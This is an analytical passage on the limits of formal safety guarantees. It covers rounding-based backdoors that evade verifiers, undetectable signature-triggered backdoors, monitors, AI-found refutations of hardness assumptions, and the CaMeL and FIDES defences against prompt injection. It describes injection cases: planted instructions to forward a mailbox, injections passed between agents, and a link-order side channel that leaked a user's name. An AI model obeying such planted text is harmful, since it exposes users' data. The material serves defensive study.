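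The researchers tried ten combinations of verifiers and settings, and all ten missed this backdoor, though it never activated in the eight computing environments they tested. All ten also missed a simpler backdoor triggered by the number format, which did activate. The network was 98.11 percent accurate in one format and 0.11 percent accurate in the other. All ten caught a third backdoor. With one software library on a graphics processor, the network containing that backdoor was 0.11 percent accurate when it received images one at a time and 98.11 percent accurate when it received ten at a time.

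Someone had to plant these backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show how often honestly trained networks misbehave because of rounding. The result matters most to a company that accepts a network and its certificate from a stranger. A short test would have exposed the format backdoor if it had used the same number format as the deployed system. This supports the second view's advice to test the real machine.

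Developers can also narrow the gap by fixing the number format, the rounding rule and the order of operations. A verifier that follows the same steps then gives bounds that hold for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions like these, because covering every possible order would take too much computation. Developers can instead have the network calculate with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order unless the total grows too large for the format. The gate uses only whole numbers, so it largely avoids the problem.

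### Assumptions about physical systems

Engineers who prove things about cars, drones and robots have to describe the surroundings too. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed the assumptions behind such proofs. In their notation, $m$ is the model, $x$ is the data used in the design, $w$ is the real system and $e$ is its environment. The proved property is $\hat G$, the corresponding property of the real system is $G$, and $A$ is the assumption that connects them:

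$$\hat G(m,x)\;\wedge\;A(w,e,m,x)\;\Rightarrow\;G(w,e).$$

Li and colleagues require $A$ to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong.

The researchers read 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on control, verification and monitoring during operation. They identified 423 assumptions, some of them only implicit, and 321 guarantees. They developed 14 labels for the assumptions, comparing and merging labels until they fitted every case, and sorted the labels into four categories. Because an assumption can have more than one label, the shares below are out of the 637 labels assigned.

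| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | How the model simplifies the system, whether it fits, and properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults and attacks, and outside tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Motion, limits of motors and brakes, starting conditions, and timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensors and perception |

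Perception errors are a well-known cause of accidents, but assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers do not state the link between perception and safety. They also found that papers rarely state assumptions in a precise, testable form, but they did not count how many papers tested their assumptions.

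Assumptions about human behaviour were among the least common, but this is less significant than it seems because the survey deliberately left out research on how people interact with these systems. Some other gaps may also be due more to journal page limits than to careless engineering.

One of the surveyed papers proves a controller safe under the precise assumption that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive sensor readings are missing. With $m=10$ and $k=2$, for example, a simple counter can check whether more than two readings have been missing in any ten consecutive readings so far. The most common kind of assumption in the survey is that a model simplifies the world in the right way, and nobody has a similar counter for that.

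### People who react to the agent

Suppose the company wants to prove that its agent won't lose money to fraud. The gate's theorem doesn't prove this, since the owner might sign a fraudster's account. The proof would need a world model that covers every action the agent can take and its consequences. The model would also need to include facts the agent can't see, such as who really controls an account.

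The model would also have to include people, who respond to what the agent does. Employees tired of delays may ask the owner to sign accounts in bulk. After a hundred harmless requests, the owner may stop phoning suppliers to check. Attackers will notice which invoices get paid and imitate them.

A world model trained on a company's past records may predict them well, but Zou (2026) argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that this is not enough for safety. Such models learn which things tend to occur together, while a safety argument often has to establish what would happen if someone changed the conditions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this distinction central to the study of causes.

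For example, suppose 1,050 large invoices arrived last year and 52 were fraudulent. A clerk phoned every supplier before paying, caught 50 of the frauds and paid the other 1,000 invoices. Only 2 of the 1,000 paid invoices were fraudulent, so a model trained on payments learns that large payments are almost always safe. The agent relies on the model and pays every invoice without phoning. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks an action that someone takes regardless of the usual circumstances,

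$$P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{paid})=\tfrac{2}{1000}=0.2\%,\qquad P(\text{fraud}\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{pay}))=\tfrac{52}{1050}\approx 5\%.$$

Testing the model on more of last year's payments would not reveal the problem, because the clerk phoned before making those too. Paying a small random sample of invoices without phoning could reveal it, but would measure only how much fraud people attempt now. Once attackers learned that the clerk no longer phones, they would send more forged invoices, and the 5 percent would also be too low.

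### Models that allow more than can happen

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that a model needn't predict what people or machines will do if it covers a wide enough range of possible behavior, as the model of the heated tank did by allowing for any disturbance within a limit.

This reply assumes that nothing outside the model ever happens. Like the safety property, that is a claim about every case, so a year of readings within the limit doesn't prove it. Physics sometimes provides better support. A heater connected through a fuse, for instance, can draw only so much power before the fuse blows. Li and colleagues point out that papers often replace random variation with a fixed worst-case limit, which makes it unclear how much assurance the guarantee gives. The theorem about the tank is the same however often disturbances exceed the limit.

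A cautious model of people can work well if the property being proved doesn't depend on their judgement. The gate's proof holds whatever emails attackers send and whatever they write into the payee list, so it requires no theory of how attackers think. Only the owner's judgement matters, and the theorem treats every account the owner signs as approved.

That solution doesn't work for the stronger claim that the company never pays a fraudster. If the model allows the owner to sign anything, the owner can sign a fraudulent request, and the proof fails. The proof may succeed if the model assumes that the owner always recognises fraud, but that assumption is implausible. Any assumption between these extremes needs evidence about how well the owner judges requests, including those meant to deceive.

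### Monitors that look for broken assumptions

The other reply is to use a runtime monitor to detect a broken assumption. For missing sensor readings, the monitor only has to count them, and it can switch the machine to a backup controller when three out of ten are missing.

Even this simple monitor depends on the assumptions that it works correctly, that it detects the failure early enough to act, and that the backup is safe in the situation at hand. The last assumption is easy to overlook. Stopping is a reasonable backup for a car on an empty street, but not on a railway crossing. Zou makes the related point that a system must detect a change in conditions and also work out what it means for safety.

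Many assumptions have no simple counter, so engineers use statistical monitors. One method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to set a margin that should contain a chosen share of future errors. Li and colleagues note that the confidence this provides can't be trusted once conditions no longer resemble the past ones. The monitor may therefore fail for the same reason as the system it monitors.

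Monitors have similar limits in hardware. Error-correcting memory only partly defends against Rowhammer, because it typically repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but may miss three. Spectre leaks secrets without producing a wrong value that such a check could catch, and switching to a backup controller cannot undo the leak.

Payments are easier to protect because the company can add a delay. If the bank holds each payment for a day, someone can compare the bank's list with the gate's log before the money leaves and find any payment that bypassed the gate. This assumes the attacker can't alter the bank's list or persuade the bank to skip the delay.

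### When a world model is good enough

A model may be good enough for one property and useless for another, so the question makes sense only for a particular guarantee and a particular set of actions. The model must rule out some observable events, or nothing could show it to be wrong. People can look for those events where the agent will work, while it chooses its own actions, and pay outsiders to try to cause them. One such event refutes the model. A long and determined search that finds none is evidence for the model, but only the empirical kind that a test record provides.

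Li and colleagues recommend reporting how badly a guarantee fails when the model is slightly wrong. The car in the earlier example needs 12 metres to stop and brakes when it estimates that the obstacle is 15 metres away. If the estimate is too high by $E$ metres, the car stops $3-E$ metres from the obstacle. The proof relies on $E$ being at most 1, which guarantees a gap of at least 2 metres. With an error of 1.2 metres the guarantee fails, but the gap is still 1.8 metres, and the car touches the obstacle only when the error reaches 3 metres. Engineers can tolerate much more doubt about this premise than about the premise that every payment passes through the gate, because a single overlooked payment route could empty the account.

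A trial could help settle whether world models make systems safer in practice. Developers would publish a model before deployment, record every event the model had ruled out, and compare the resulting harm with the harm from similar systems that had only been tested. For an electricity grid, a few years of good results would be informative, because the physics stays the same. For an agent that deals with people, the results would go out of date as people learned how it behaves, and developers would have to repeat the trial whenever they gave the agent new powers.

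## Guarantees that rest on unproved computational hardness

Even on perfect hardware, the company would lose money if someone forged the owner's signature. The gate would check the forgery exactly as the proof describes, find it valid and release the payment.

Nobody has proved that forgery is hard for this signature scheme, or for any other that lets the public check signatures. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The question is still open, and Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he doesn't expect to live to see an answer. Cryptographers instead prove the weaker claim that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve a well-known problem that people believe is hard.

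### Turning a forger into a solver

Suppose the owner uses RSA signatures. The public key is a small number $e$ and a very large number $N$, which is the product of two secret primes. To sign an account number $m$, the owner applies a hash function $H$, which scrambles any text into a number below $N$. The owner then uses the primes to find a number $\sigma$ such that $\sigma^e$ leaves the remainder $H(m)$ when divided by $N$. The gate can check this without knowing the primes.

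People believe it is hard, without knowing the primes, to find an $x$ such that $x^e$ leaves a given random remainder $y$. The security proof is a reduction, a method for turning any successful forger into a program that finds such an $x$.

The solver runs the forger and supplies the hash values that it requests. For every account except one, the solver picks a random $r$ and gives the remainder of $r^e$ as the hash. This makes $r$ a valid signature for that account, which the solver can supply if the forger requests it. For the remaining account, chosen at random, the solver gives $y$ as the hash. If the forger produces a signature for that account, the signature is the $x$ that the solver needs. The hash values don't reveal which account is special, so a forger that requests $q$ of them picks the special account with probability $1/q$.

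Let $\varepsilon$ be the forger's chance of success, and let $\delta$ be the best chance that any program has of solving the hard problem in about the same time. The solver succeeds with probability of at least $\varepsilon/q$, so

$$\varepsilon\le q\,\delta.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is one in a trillion. The gate's account numbers have ten digits, so a forger can ask for at most $10^{10}$ hash values, and the bound on its chance of success is 1 percent. If the owner used the same key to sign documents of any kind, a forger could try $10^{18}$ of them, and the bound would be a million, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the owner would need a larger key with a $\delta$ of $10^{-27}$.

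A reduction that loses a large factor like this is called loose. In a series of papers starting in 2004, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the word "proof" is misleading when the reduction is loose, because engineers usually choose key sizes as if the reduction had lost nothing. Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in 2006 that their criticism rested on misconceptions about theoretical research in cryptography.

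Better reductions are a more practical reply. In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron replaced $q$ with about 2.7 times the number of signatures that the owner issues. With 1,000 suppliers, this lowers the bound from 1 percent to about 2.7 in a billion. Three years later Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang showed that adding one unpredictable bit to each message before hashing reduces the loss to a factor of about 2. A single bit is unlikely to make forgery millions of times harder in practice, so the loose bound was probably a weakness of the proof and not of the scheme. But this inference relies on judgement about something the theorem does not establish, as Koblitz and Menezes had complained.

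The proof also assumes that the hash function's values are completely random, which is not true of any real hash function. Cryptographers accept this assumption mostly because attacks that exploit the difference have appeared only against contrived schemes.

### Whether a hardness assumption is empirical

In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from about two years earlier on why he believed several hardness assumptions. His first reason was always that many people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed, which he called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. He had a better reason for P versus NP, because a fast algorithm for one of the hardest problems in NP would give fast algorithms for all of them. He had no comparable theorem for the other assumptions, so he could add only his opinion.

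Unlike a premise about memory chips, a hardness assumption is either true everywhere or false everywhere, and its truth can't change over time. But people support it as they would a scientific hypothesis, by trying and failing to refute it, and a single efficient algorithm would refute it.

The company's premise is even closer to an ordinary empirical claim. For any particular public key, a short program that forges signatures exists, because a program could contain the owner's private key. The company assumes that nobody has such a program or can find one, which depends on what people and AI systems know as well as on mathematics. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway made a similar point about hash functions in 2006.

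### The refutations of October 2026

Four hardness assumptions that researchers had relied on for years were refuted in October 2026. Two of them concern satisfiability. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, each condition involving at most three of them, and the question is whether any of the $2^n$ possible choices of values meets every condition. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time. Its strong version, SETH, concerns $k$-SAT, in which each condition may involve up to $k$ variables. SETH is the conjecture that as $k$ grows, no algorithm can do much better than trying every choice.

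OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Fortnow gives its running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic had its own refutation, and its *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

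The other two assumptions concern everyday problems with fairly fast algorithms. 3SUM asks whether any three of $n$ given numbers sum to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network with $n$ points. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) gave slightly faster algorithms for both.

| Assumption | Running time it said no algorithm could beat | New running time |
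|---|---|---|
| ETH | $2^{cn}$ for 3-SAT, for some $c>0$ | $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ |
| SETH | $2^{(1-\epsilon)n}$ for $k$-SAT, for every $\epsilon>0$ once $k$ is large enough | The same, for every fixed $k$ |
| 3SUM | About $n^2$ | $n^{1.9992}$ |
| APSP | About $n^3$ | $n^{2.9995}$ |

The 3SUM result came about when an Anthropic employee asked a Claude model to check and improve some experimental cryptographic constructions. These rely on the assumption that, in a network with a number on each link, it is hard to find a group of $k$ linked points whose link numbers add up to zero. Claude instead found an algorithm that refutes this assumption, along with the assumptions that 3SUM and APSP are hard.

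Alman and Vassilevska Williams, leading experts on such algorithms, had earlier tried similar approaches starting from other algebraic identities and failed. The identity that worked dates from 1981. They also report that many researchers had come to regard a closely related problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field.

Their paper lists assumptions that the new method did not seem to threaten. One was SETH, which was refuted three weeks later. Another was that $k$-SUM, the version of 3SUM with $k$ numbers, is hard for $k$ of 4 or more. By 17 November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had refuted that assumption for every odd $k$.

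### What fell and what did not

Researchers had proved many theorems of the form "if ETH is true, this other problem is hard". Those theorems are still valid, but they are no longer a reason to think the other problem is hard, though Fortnow points out that it still may be. For example, the presumed hardness of 3SUM had been the main reason to think that nobody could quickly find three points on a line among $n$ points in the plane. Alman and Vassilevska Williams know of no faster method for that problem, and whether one exists is now an open question.

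When many results depend on one assumption, more people examine it, which is an advantage on the third view. The drawback is that a single algorithm can quickly undermine all of those results.

There is almost no effect on practical computing. With a billion numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is only about 1.6 percent smaller than $n^2$, and the new algorithm's hidden constant factor is enormous. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

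A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself break deployed cryptography either. An attacker could write "these two numbers multiply to $N$" as a 3-SAT problem and solve it to recover the key owner's primes. For a 2,048-bit key, encoding ordinary long multiplication takes about four million variables. If one ignores the hidden constant, the new bound for that many variables is about $2^{3{,}800{,}000}$ steps, whereas the best published factoring method needs roughly $2^{112}$. Fortnow says that translating other problems in NP into 3-SAT, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, also adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no improvement.

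Cryptographers have never relied on the assumption that factoring takes exponential time. They have known of faster methods for decades and choose keys large enough to leave a safety margin.

### Attacks on real signature schemes

AI has also been shrinking that margin. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures under old 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

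Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, puts the reduction in computation at a factor of 3.5 and the number of queries needed for one forgery at four billion. If those queries have to go to the device that holds the key, an owner who signs a few payees a week faces little risk. A factor of 3.5 is also small relative to a modern key's security margin, since it would reduce $2^{112}$ steps only to about $2^{110}$.

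A margin gives much less protection when someone finds a flaw in a scheme's structure. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review for a US government standard. In July 2026, Claude found a hidden symmetry in it after working largely alone for about 60 hours. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that this cut the work needed to recover a key in the smallest test version from $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

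At the end of November rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name an algorithm. As of 5 December nobody had published evidence of a break, according to Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*

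A few people know of a weakness in some scheme, and the company can't find out whether that scheme protects its payee list.

### Hardness assumptions in AI assurance

Several methods of vouching for AI systems and their outputs also depend on unproved computational hardness. In signed provenance, for example, a camera or image generator attaches a signature recording where a picture came from. If someone learns to forge the signatures, old pictures become doubtful along with new ones. Even a genuine signature shows only that the device signed the file, so a person can get a fake picture signed by photographing it on a screen.

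Another method lets a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer. The provider first publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, then sends with each answer a proof that a model with that fingerprint computed it. If it is hard to find two models with the same fingerprint and hard to fake the proofs, the provider can't secretly substitute a cheaper model. The proof does not show whether the answer is correct or harmless.

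Some watermarks for AI-written text also rely on computational hardness. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir built a watermark that someone with a secret key can detect. Without the key, nobody can feasibly distinguish the marked text from the model's ordinary output, as long as certain functions are hard to reverse. Even if that assumption holds, a person can rewrite the text until the watermark is gone.

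Hardness can help an attacker as well as a defender. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in 2022 how a contractor who trains a network for a client could hide a backdoor in it. In their first construction, the network checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature. Almost every input fails this check, and the network then behaves normally. The contractor, who holds the private key, can make small changes to any input so that it passes and the network gives whatever answer the contractor wants.

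A tester who can only send inputs to the network would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so no feasible amount of testing will find it if signatures are secure. Under a different hardness assumption, a second construction hides a backdoor in one simple kind of network even from someone who has the weights and the training data.

This is probably the best example in AI of the first view's distinction between proofs and tests. A backdoored network can pass every test that anyone has time to run. But small changes to an input can alter its answer, so the network isn't locally robust, and a sound verifier can never prove that it is. The verifier couldn't feasibly find the counterexample either, so it would time out without a verdict. A client who accepted only networks with a proof would be safe from this backdoor, but would also have to reject many networks without backdoors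 that are too large to verify.

### Borrowing cryptography's method

In 2026 Microsoft researchers and academic colleagues proposed defining the security of AI systems the way cryptographers define the security of digital signatures. They describe any AI system as an "AIOracle", with one part that turns data into a model and another that uses the model to turn a prompt into a result. They define security through a game in which the attacker has stated powers, such as seeing the model, choosing part of what it reads or tampering with its training data, and wins by producing a result that breaks a formal rule. The system is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning.

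Such definitions would let anyone comparing two defences see whether they assume the same attacker. The researchers also prove that developers can split the rule into parts, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and assign each part to a separate component. In one of their designs, a creative AI writes code and a more limited AI checks it before it runs. The creative AI has to write code that the limited AI can analyse.

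However, the researchers acknowledge that no program can compute whether an answer is correct or useful, so for many purposes nobody can write down the rule that the attacker is supposed to break. The proof for RSA signatures also rests on a problem that thousands of people have studied and that is the same for every company using RSA, whereas a proof about the two AIs would rest on the claim that nobody can fool the second AI, which is specific to one model. Each update to the model would replace that claim with a new one that nobody had yet tried to refute.

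### What failed attempts are worth now

Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. His prediction held for ten years, until AI models refuted SETH within a few weeks of being applied to such problems.

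How strongly a failed search for a flaw suggests that none exists depends on how likely the search was to find one if it did exist. Suppose someone gives a signature scheme a 10 percent chance of having a serious flaw. If decades of human effort had a 90 percent chance of exposing such a flaw and found nothing, the probability falls to about 1.1 percent. If that effort had only a 20 percent chance of exposing it, the probability falls only to about 8.2 percent. The refutations of 2026 suggest that the lower chance of detection is more realistic for some problems, because experts had overlooked an idea they could have found.

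By the same reasoning, if capable AI systems spend months attacking 2,048-bit RSA and fail, that is better evidence of its hardness than many of the earlier years provided. A reader of Fortnow's blog argued that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. Fortnow thinks the comparison doesn't hold for P versus NP, because nobody has a good approach to it, and he likens using language models on it to cavemen working together to reach the moon. On that view, even a huge failed search is weak evidence if the searchers lack the right tools.

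Outsiders can't make much use of this evidence yet, because AI companies publish their successes and rarely their failures. Birch notes that cryptography was conspicuously absent from the mathematical papers OpenAI released in October. That could mean its models found nothing, nobody asked them to look, or the company withheld what they found. A company that wanted to support a hardness assumption could report which schemes its models had attacked, for how long, and with how much computing power.

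The assumptions that were refuted in October were also unusually fragile, since an algorithm that improved an exponent by 0.0008 was enough to refute them. The gate's premise can hold despite many small improvements as long as the owner uses a large key. To guard against a structural flaw like HAWK's, the owner can sign each account with two schemes that rely on unrelated problems and have the gate require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both schemes. The company would still be relying on other people's failure to solve the two problems.

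## What design-enforced defences against prompt injection assume

The payment gate controls only one kind of action. The company's agent also sends files, books meetings and posts messages, and the owner can't sign every possible recipient in advance. Some researchers have therefore extended the idea behind the gate to everything an agent does. They accept that attackers will sometimes fool a language model, so they have a conventional program decide which actions go ahead.

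The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to split the work between two language models, so that the model that reads untrusted text has no tools.

### Sending a file to Bob

Suppose the owner writes, "Send Bob the contract draft. His address is in Monday's meeting notes." Several people can edit the notes, and one of them is an attacker.

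The first model, the planner, sees the request and a list of tools but never the notes. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, the planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For this request it would look roughly like this:

```
notes   = read_notes("Monday")
address = extract(notes, "Bob's email address")
draft   = get_file("contract draft")
send_email(address, draft)
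```

An interpreter, a conventional program, then runs the lines one by one. For the second line, it calls the other language model, the reader, and gives it the notes. The attacker may have hidden an instruction in the notes for any AI system to forward the whole mailbox. Even if that instruction fully controls the reader's output, the reader has no tools and can only return a value, which the interpreter stores under the name "address". The planner never receives the hidden text, and its program has no line that forwards a mailbox.

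But the attacker could replace Bob's address with another one, and the program would run as planned and send the contract to the wrong person. CaMeL's main addition to Willison's proposal deals with this. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their records. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the action and these records, then allows or denies the action.

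The company's policy might allow a file to go only to an address the owner typed or to someone who can already open the file. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the email. It would also block an email to Bob's real address if Bob couldn't already open the draft, and the owner would have to step in.

### Labels instead of a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, whose planner chooses one action at a time and can look at some results along the way, so it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it. Data derived from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels.

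Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker in it. An assistant working for Alex reads an email from Priya containing early sales figures, and another from Marco, who is curious about them but isn't allowed to know. A reply that draws on both emails has the readers

$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\},$$

so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own.

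Because labels spread, once the planner has read one untrusted email, every later decision counts as untrusted and the agent can do very little. FIDES therefore stores such an email where the planner cannot see it and gives the planner only a name for it. The planner can have a second model, which has no tools, examine the email and answer in a fixed format. In Bob's case, the address stays hidden and untrusted, and a policy that requires trusted recipients blocks the message.

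If the planner's query allows only a yes-or-no answer, a policy may let the planner act on that answer, since one bit is too short to contain an instruction. An attacker who can forge the context behind the answer can still cause harm, as in the refund example from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian.

### What exactly is guaranteed

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the property that CaMeL gives a single agent, which they call control-flow integrity. Let $u$ be the trusted request, $P(u)$ the program that the planner writes, and $d$ everything that arrives from untrusted sources. The property is then, in essence,

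$$\forall d\;\;\mathrm{Actions}(u,d)\in\mathrm{Paths}(P(u)).$$

The agent's actions follow one of the paths already in the program, whatever the untrusted data contains, and the policies limit what data each action may use. Like the gate's theorem, this guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of. It doesn't imply that $P(u)$ is a good program, and a planner that misunderstands the owner may still write one that emails the wrong file.

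Untrusted data can also influence which path the agent takes, and how much this matters depends on the task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for plans in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. If every branch were an independent yes-or-no choice, 4 branches would allow 16 paths and 40 would allow about a trillion. The theorem holds in both cases, but confining an agent to a trillion unreviewed paths protects people much less than confining it to 16.

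The confidentiality property behind FIDES is called explicit secrecy. It requires that any sequence of actions the agent might carry out have the same publicly visible effects in any two starting situations that differ only in their secrets. This prevents the agent from copying a secret into a public message, but an observer may still learn something from which sequence the agent chose. Costa and colleagues accept this because ruling it out would forbid almost every public action after the agent had read anything secret.

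Some attacks fall outside both guarantees. A planted line in an email might make the reader return an empty or false summary, which the agent then delivers as planned. Costa and colleagues did not count such cases as successful injections if the agent's actions stayed the same and no confidential data leaked.

### Seven premises

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The user's request is trusted | Assumed |
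| Data has the right labels | Assumed |
| The policies express what the user wants | Assumed, with some testing on benchmark tasks |
| Every action passes through the interpreter | Assumed, and false for some current tools |
| The interpreter is correct | Tested as software; partly proved for FIDES as an algorithm |
| Side channels are closed | Assumed, but known to be partly false |
| People answer approval prompts with care | Tested, with poor results |

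The first premise fails when one agent gives instructions to another, though it seems safe when a person types the request. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data, without changing their plans. The coordinating agent then included the instruction in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

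Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any system where one agent calls another, some tool returns untrusted data, and agents can pass results along, untrusted data affects an agent's plan for at least one request. To prevent this, they send instructions and data separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

#### Labels and policies

For the FIDES experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This was a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but it relied on a list of the places where attackers would write. Companies don't have such a list, so their labels involve guesses. For instance, GitHub's server can label files from private repositories as trusted, but that label becomes wrong if an employee pastes a customer's email into one of the files.

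Developers can also forget to label tools. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental release of FIDES in May, warns that the software treats a tool without labels as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation for the same feature says the default is untrusted and public. If the software does trust unlabelled tools, a developer who relied on the documentation could leave the agent open to injection.

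Both versions use "public" as the default, which is the riskier choice for secrets. In Microsoft's main example, a bug report tricks an agent into reading a file of passwords and posting it as a comment. FIDES blocks the comment because the developer labelled the file's contents private. Without that label, the confidentiality check would allow the passwords to be posted.

In Costa and colleagues' experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the security came from FIDES's policy checks, while hiding untrusted data mostly let the agent get more work done under those policies. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES with its policy checks turned off still allowed 21, about as many as an earlier defence that only removed tools the task didn't seem to need. With the checks on, no injection succeeded, even with the ordinary planner.

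CaMeL's policies apply to one action at a time, so a rule that allows each payment to a supplier separately could allow all forty payments. Nikolaou and colleagues address part of this weakness by checking the whole plan before it runs. Their tool translates the plan into a finite model and tests it against rules about order, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. The tool assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans. A language model can also draft the rules from English, which again raises the question of whether a formal statement matches its requirement.

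#### Actions and channels that escape the checks

An interpreter can check only the actions that reach it. Microsoft has added experimental label tracking to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but the feature currently enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's server.

The interpreter is ordinary software. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's developers acknowledged its lack of formality as a limitation. Costa and colleagues show that FIDES's central algorithm can enforce explicit secrecy, assuming the language model always gives the same output for the same input. That result doesn't cover the Python package the company would run. But an interpreter is much easier to verify than a language model, so engineers could prove part of this premise.

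Side channels are harder to close. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) notes that CaMeL's developers acknowledge some remain, and explicit secrecy does not cover timing or the length of network messages. An agent's choices can also leak information, as in a case Willison reported in July 2026. Anthropic had limited Claude's web-reading tool to addresses that the user or a search had supplied and links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them.

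Every address complied with the rule, but the order of the visits encoded the secret. Each visit was a choice among 26 links, so it could reveal up to 4.7 bits. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had opened. FIDES could have blocked the visits by treating every choice the model makes after seeing private data as private, but that would also block many harmless visits.

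#### Asking the user

When a policy blocks something the user wants, these systems can ask for approval. Willison describes a test that Anthropic reported in August, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. In each session, one permission prompt was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. If people answered FIDES's prompts the same way, an attacker who triggered a prompt would usually get through, and the property would no longer hold for every input, but only where nobody approved a blocked action.

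Microsoft argues that labels make prompts rarer and more informative, because the agent asks only when an action breaks a policy and can show where the untrusted data came from. That could well make people more careful, but the 1,053 testers saw a different kind of prompt, so their results don't show whether it does. For its most dangerous actions, the company can avoid relying on people's care by configuring FIDES to block them outright.

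### What the protection costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 percent for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reported a much larger drop in tasks completed when it tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. These results depend heavily on the language model and on how well researchers fit CaMeL to each tool. For example, the planner has to know the format of a tool's output in advance, but AgentDojo's own descriptions don't specify it.

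Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design, because it cannot distinguish a forged bill from a real one. With GPT-4o, it completed 52.5 percent of the banking tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 98.8 percent.

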